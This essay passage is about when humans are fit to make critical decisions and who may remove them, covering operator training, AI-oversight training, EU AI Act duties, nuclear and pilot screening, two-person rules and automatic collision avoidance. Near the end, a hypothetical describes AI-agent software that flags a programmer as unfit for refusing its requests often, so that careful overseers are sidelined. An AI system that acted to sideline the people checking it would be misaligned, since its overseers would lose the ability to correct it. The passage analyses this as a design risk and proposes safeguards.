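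There is less evidence that courses on the FAA's five hazardous attitudes have a lasting effect. The FAA reported in a 1991 advisory circular that an operator flying about 400,000 hours a year cut its accident rate by 54% after using the agency's decision-making materials in refresher training. But the circular does not compare the operator with similar companies that did not use them. A company may well introduce a course after an unusually bad year, and its accidents would then probably fall anyway, as they would have in the munitions factory without the foreman's lecture.

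Training of this kind is unlikely to help with bad intentions, such as those of a controller who hides a leak to protect his bonus. It might even teach him which signs an inspector looks for.

### What carries over and how long it lasts

Trainers say that learning transfers when people can use it at work. A simulator can leave out some details of the plant, but it has to present the cues that operators will use there and make them choose a response. If every exercise begins with an alarm, for instance, trainees never practise noticing a fault that doesn't trigger one.

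People also lose skills they don't use after training. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined studies of this loss and found that after more than a year without use, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. That would put an average trainee at the 8th percentile of people who had just finished the course. Mental skills faded faster than physical ones, which fits research on pilots. Skills for rare emergencies are especially likely to fade, because operators seldom use them at work.

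To illustrate what this means for refresher training, suppose an operator has a 90% chance of handling a rare fault correctly just after practising it, and that this chance falls towards 30%, with the gap halving every six months.

| Time between practice sessions | Chance just before the next session | Average chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 45% | 62% |
| 6 months | 60% | 73% |
| 3 months | 72% | 81% |

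An operator tested at the end of each session would score 90% in every row. To find out how well she would handle the fault on an ordinary day, the employer has to test her before the refresher. The figures are invented, and real skills fade at different rates, but a few unannounced tests would show which skills need practice most often.

Training with an aid that fails may affect people's behavior for longer than it affects their trust. In one experiment, 45 people trained with an aid that either worked perfectly, gave wrong diagnoses or missed faults. When they returned a week later, the groups' differences in trust disappeared during the three-hour test. Yet people who had trained with missed faults were still very likely to be misled when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, so practice with one kind of failure had not prepared them for the other.

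### Training people to oversee AI

Most of the few recent tests of training for AI users have studied short courses for people who are not professional overseers. In one of the clearest, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some high-school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. All the students then worked on math puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, and half of the suggestions were wrong.

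Students accepted 52% of the wrong suggestions overall, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this share. The students who had read it also rejected more of the correct suggestions. The text seems to have made them more reluctant to accept advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. They had read about errors but had not practised finding any, like the students in Berlin who had received only a warning. Training in AI literacy also did not fully protect the physicians in the trial that Sánchez reviewed.

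People can know a subject well without knowing how to supervise an automated system that works on it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three computer scientists or psychologists to check an AI system's grading of student tests in their own field. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Others used approaches they found more satisfying, such as working out where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline grades.

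The participants also wanted a clearer idea of what their job was. Faas and colleagues used their findings to suggest how to design the software and did not test a course, but a trainer could also use them to teach overseers how to choose which cases to check. The trainer could then test their choices on a set of cases with known errors. An experiment could compare this training with a lecture on the limits of AI and test both groups again after six months.

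### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires competent oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, can interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and can stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

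These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas the Act lists, including hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A tool that only writes code will usually fall outside both groups, so the duties won't protect most programmers from approval fatigue.

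The Act does not specify how many hours of training overseers need, what they must practise or how often they must repeat it. An annual slideshow about automation bias, which an employer might use to comply, would probably make little difference, judging by the Berlin students who had received only a warning. Employers could use the extra time before the duties apply to stage failures of their own systems and record how many their overseers catch.

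## Removing a person from a decision

Rest and training do not make every operator fit for every decision, and some decisions come too quickly for either to help. An employer can then relieve the operator for a shift, exclude them from the role, require a second person's consent, or give the decision to a machine. Each of these helps only if the person or machine that takes over judges the case better. A controller who has been awake for 20 hours may still diagnose a pump she has run for years better than a rested colleague who has never seen it fail. The colleague also starts without knowing the current state of the plant.

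### Testing fitness for duty

Fitness-for-duty programmes are meant to identify unfit operators before they do harm. As of early 2025, American nuclear plants had to test workers at random for drugs and alcohol. A worker lost unescorted access to the plant for at least 14 days after a first positive result, for five years after a second, and permanently after a third. A urine test can reveal past drug use but not current impairment, which a reaction test before the shift can measure without identifying the cause.

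Any such test makes mistakes, and these matter most when few people are unfit. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 operators (2%) are unfit, and that a test flags 80% of unfit people (its sensitivity in the medical sense, not d') and clears 90% of fit people (its specificity). The test will flag 16 unfit people and miss four, who will start work. It will also flag 98 fit people, so only 14% of those it flags are unfit.

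Whether the plant should send all 114 home depends on who replaces them. Suppose an unfit operator gets 30% of difficult decisions wrong and a fit one 10%. If each flagged operator faced one such decision, they would make about 15 errors in total. Replacements who know the plant less well and get 15% wrong would make about 17. Sending the flagged operators home would then make the plant slightly less safe, even though the test classified 90% of the operators correctly.

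A second test of the 114, equally accurate and independent of the first, would flag about 13 unfit people and 10 fit ones. Those 23 would make about five errors and their replacements about three, so removing them would help. However, seven of the 20 unfit operators would remain at work instead of four. The second test must also make different mistakes from the first, since a fit operator who fails a test because of a harmless medicine will probably fail the same test again.

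### The nuclear weapons reliability programme

The US armed forces screen people who work with nuclear weapons through the Personnel Reliability Program, one of the most elaborate exclusion schemes. The rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), which combines a manual for all the services with the Air Force's additions. A "certifying official", usually the unit's commander, judges each person's reliability from a security investigation, personnel and medical records, and an interview. Supervisors and colleagues then keep watching for signs of trouble, on and off duty.

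The grounds for exclusion include dishonesty, crime, unpaid debts, misuse of drugs or alcohol, mental disorder and breaches of security. For most of them, the manual lists circumstances that count in the person's favour. An official may decide, for instance, that someone's emotional instability came from a bereavement or a marital breakup and has since passed. Officials have no discretion over a few grounds, such as drug trafficking or the loss of a security clearance. Another ground is the official's loss of confidence in the person, so a commander's opinion can be enough to start the process.

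The programme distinguishes temporary problems from lasting ones. An official can suspend someone who is under short-term stress or taking a sedating medicine for up to three months, and can extend the suspension in three-month steps to a maximum of one year. If the problem still makes the person unreliable, the official must decertify them. The official gives the reasons in writing within 15 working days, and a more senior officer must approve the decision.

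Decertification goes on the person's permanent record, but they can return if its cause is resolved. Someone with an alcohol disorder can apply to return after intensive treatment, a year of strict aftercare and a favourable psychological evaluation. The right to object varies by service. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), the Army and Navy let people answer the charge in writing, and the Navy also lets members appeal against the senior officer's decision. Air Force members can only ask a higher authority to reconsider.

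GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), an audit for Congress, describes an earlier procedure called temporary decertification, which took effect as soon as an official received information that appeared to be a ground for removal. The Department of Defense abolished it in 2015 and made commanders solely accountable for deciding who was fit. This gave commanders more discretion to assess a case before acting, but it also increased the risk that they would misjudge it.

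In early 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 security staff whom the programme had excluded, and 2,628 of them, or 83%, regained their eligibility. Not all of these exclusions were necessarily mistakes. Some people may have recovered from medical problems, and the programme had dropped some of its grounds for exclusion, including poor performance after hypnosis. The Air Force can't easily learn how many people it was wrong to exclude, because they had no chance to show how they would have performed.

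### Germanwings flight 9525

Excluding unfit operators can also make them harder to find, because it gives them a reason to hide that they are unfit. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit. The co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and did not answer the captain's calls or open the reinforced door. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people. BEA, the French air accident investigator, concluded that the co-pilot had planned the crash to kill himself.

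The pilot had suffered from depression in 2009, and his medical certificate noted it. Doctors renewed the certificate every year without a new psychiatric assessment, most recently in July 2014. He fell ill again that December. Between examinations, the system relied on pilots to report when they were unfit, but he did not report his illness. He saw several doctors, one of whom diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash. They prescribed antidepressants and signed him off work, but none told the authorities. Over three months he was off sick six times and flew on 35 days, and no colleague reported a concern.

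The BEA thought he had probably feared losing his career. His insurance would have made a single payment of about €60,000, roughly what his training had cost, and covered none of his lost income. His illness may also have impaired his ability to judge his own fitness, so we can't tell how much of his silence was due to fear. But healthy pilots will also tend to hide a problem if reporting it seems to harm them more than it improves safety, and they may overestimate how well they can compensate for it.

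In the screening example, suppose the test relies on honest answers, and half of the unfit people it would have caught learn to hide their symptoms. It then catches eight unfit people instead of 16 but still flags 98 fit people. An employer who responds with harsher penalties gives the rest more reason to lie.

BEA therefore recommended changes so that pilots would lose less by being honest about their health. Airlines could offer grounded pilots other work and better insurance, and set up confidential support groups run by fellow pilots. Regulators could let pilots fly on some antidepressants under medical supervision, as Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States already did. The agency also wanted clearer rules on when doctors should report a dangerous patient. Under German law, doctors who broke confidentiality could face up to a year in prison, and the exception for "imminent danger"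 was undefined. A duty to report could frighten pilots away from doctors, which may be one reason the agency wanted governments to adopt its recommendations as a package.

The agency did not recommend giving every pilot in-depth psychological tests for serious mental illness, which most experts considered inappropriate. It preferred closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness.

Since February 2021, European Union rules have required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start commercial flying and to give them access to a support programme. In 2024 a committee advising the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended a way for pilots to disclose mental health conditions without punishment. William Hoffman and colleagues reported in 2022 that 56% of 3,765 American pilots they surveyed had at some time avoided health care because they feared losing their medical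 certificate, although pilots with such worries may have been more likely to respond. It will be hard to tell whether such reforms work, because a rise in reported depression could mean that more pilots are ill or that fewer are hiding it.

### A second person's consent

Soon after the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant in the cockpit could have unlocked the door. BEA thought another person might also deter a suicidal pilot, but it knew of deliberate crashes with both pilots in the cockpit. Letting more people into the cockpit also created a security risk. EASA relaxed its advice in 2016, and German airlines dropped the rule the following year.

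A second person helps most when they understand what the first is doing and can stop it. Under US nuclear rules, an uncertified person does not count as having access to a weapon if they are watched by certified people who are "capable of detecting unauthorized actions", so a cook could not be the one watching a missile technician.

A second opinion also helps more when it is independent of the first. Suppose each of two programmers would approve 20% of an AI agent's dangerous commands and 97% of its safe ones. If both must consent and they judge independently, they will approve only 4% of the dangerous commands and 94% of the safe ones. If the second trusts the first, they will still approve 20% of the dangerous ones. Two programmers who are exhausted at 4 a.m., or who read the same misleading summary, will fall between these two cases.

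Requiring a second person's consent makes every action less likely, including the right one. If each of two controllers would correctly start the emergency cooling 90% of the time, and they judge independently, both will agree to start it only 81% of the time. The rule therefore suits actions that are hard to undo and seldom urgent, such as deleting a database. It doesn't suit an emergency shutdown, which either person should be able to start alone. On the USS John S. McCain, requiring both stations to confirm a transfer of steering might have prevented the confusion, but the captain had chosen a mode without that requirement.

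### Letting the machine take over

A fighter pilot in a steep dive may have no time to consult anyone, and may be unconscious. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over the controls, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The system locates the aircraft by satellite positioning and compares its predicted path with a digital terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*.

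The system activates at the last instant to avoid interfering with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Under an Air Combat Command design rule, it should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery by holding down a switch on the control stick. The system does not have to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or staring at a target, since all three lead to the same flight path.

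Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. DefenceTalk counts 34 such F-16 crashes in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The Air Force began installing the system on F-16s in September 2014, and it has saved 13 pilots in 12 incidents, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. In one incident, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness on a training flight and the aircraft righted itself.

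These figures come from the system's makers and users, and a "save" is a judgment about what would otherwise have happened, though a fairly safe one when the pilot was unconscious. A count of saves also leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent and any harm it did. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. To check that, we would need the crash rate per flying hour with and without the system, on similar aircraft and missions.

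Even so, the case for this transfer is strong. At that moment the pilot is either unconscious or has almost no time left to use their judgment. Nearly everyone also agrees on the right outcome, so engineers can test the system against it thousands of times. The pilot can switch the system off if a map or sensor is faulty, but so can a pilot who intends to crash. The Germanwings aircraft sounded ground warnings before the impact but could not pull up by itself. A system that did so might have saved the passengers, but only if the co-pilot had been unable to switch it off.

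### Decisions without an agreed right answer

Decisions to use force are different because only some parts have a factual answer, such as whether a vehicle belongs to an enemy army. The laws of war forbid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military advantage, and there is no agreed scale for weighing one against the other. An engineer cannot show that a machine makes this judgment better than a person if experts disagree about which judgment is right.

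A person can be involved in a decision without exercising judgment. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey describes five levels of control, from a person who deliberates about a target before any attack to a weapon that chooses and attacks on its own. Sharkey, who chaired a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, rejects three of the five. In one of these, a person approves each target that a program selects, and in another, the person has a short time to veto it. He expects automation bias to lead people to accept the program's choice in both cases, and cites an experiment in which people supervising missiles did significantly worse when the computer's recommendations were wrong. He would accept letting a person choose from a list of targets only if that person had enough time and attention to assess them.

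His evidence shows that approval is a weak safeguard. The same evidence could support giving people more control or, if a machine were reliable enough, giving them less. Anyone arguing for more control has to explain why a person should decide even though people make mistakes.

Accountability is one such reason, because a court can punish a soldier for an unlawful killing, while punishing a missile would make no sense. One reply is that commanders, manufacturers and states can answer for what a weapon does, and legal scholars have proposed ways to hold them liable. As Elish warned, an operator who had only 10 seconds to press a veto button may be a convenient person to blame. If she does not meet the conditions for responsibility that Sterz and colleagues set out, keeping her there does not make the decision more accountable, even though it gives a court someone to try.

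People can also refuse unlawful orders. In 1968 the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and Vietnamese villagers at My Lai and stopped some of the killing. But other soldiers had killed hundreds of people there, so the case also shows that many people obey. A designer could in principle build a weapon that would not fire on civilians and never acted out of rage. But whoever controls the software could remove the restriction from every weapon at once, while a commander who wants a massacre has to persuade many soldiers separately.

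A person may also recognise a case that nobody foresaw, as Petrov did when he doubted the satellite warning. The crew of the USS Vincennes, however, misread a display that was correct, and two cases can't show which outcome is more typical. Machines have a particular weakness, because copies of the same program tend to make the same mistake everywhere. If 1,000 people each have a 2% chance of misjudging a strange signal, and judge independently, about 20 of them will. If one program with a 1% chance of error replaces them all, the expected number of mistakes falls to 10, but there is a 1% chance of 1,000 mistakes at once. Where a single disaster could be irreversible, the people may be the safer choice.

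*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) accepts for the sake of argument that machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, but still objects to autonomous weapons. The law permits soldiers to attack a legitimate target but does not require it, so a soldier may spare an enemy he could lawfully kill. A machine that attacked whenever the law allowed would remove that mercy from war. Shany and Shereshevsky consider the freedom to hold back essential to human dignity.

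Their argument does not depend on machines making errors, so better technology would not refute it. But designers could program a weapon to hold back in some cases, and a commander could exercise restraint before sending it. Shany and Shereshevsky would presumably reply that mercy under a rule is no longer a choice about a particular person. A harder objection is that frightened or vengeful soldiers also use more force than the law allows. If machines would kill fewer civilians, preserving the soldier's freedom to choose would mean more civilian deaths. Whether those deaths are acceptable is a moral question that accuracy tests cannot settle.

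### Who may declare an operator unfit?

Whoever removes an operator from a decision also has limited judgment. Commanders may keep a doubtful operator because they are short of staff, or exclude a sound one because they fear blame. They may also lack experience. Before October 2015, Air Force commanders outside the nuclear field often did the first review of people moving into nuclear jobs. Officials told GAO that these commanders tended to apply the standards too strictly or too loosely. The Air Force then gave much of this work to a central office with experienced staff, though the final decision stayed with the person's new commander.

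It seems sensible for a doctor to assess an illness, a supervisor to say what the job demands, and someone who doesn't have to fill the shift to review the decision. The operator should know the reasons and be able to answer them, particularly since many people flagged by a screening test will be fit to work. In an emergency, a supervisor may have to remove the operator first and hear objections afterwards.

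Software could decide more quickly to remove an operator, for instance with body sensors like those the US Army tested on its pilots. The danger is greater when the operator supervises the same system that declares her unfit. Suppose an AI agent's software tracks how often a programmer refuses its requests, and treats frequent refusals as a sign that she is tired or confused. If a faulty update raises the share of dangerous requests from 1% to 20%, a careful programmer will refuse far more requests. The software will then remove her when she is most useful, but classify a colleague who approves everything as fit.

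This can happen even if the agent has no wish to escape supervision, simply because the software measures a person's judgment by how often they agree with the agent. Whether the person catches planted errors would be a better measure, because someone other than the agent knows the right answers. An employer could also separate the power to question a person's judgment from the power to take over their decisions. Software that suspects fatigue could pause the agent and call another person, but the agent could not approve its own requests in the meantime.

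A pilot who is seconds from the ground has no time to pause, so Auto GCAS has to act alone. Its engineers designed it to check only whether the aircraft is about to crash, not whether the pilot is fit to fly, and it returns control once the danger has passed.
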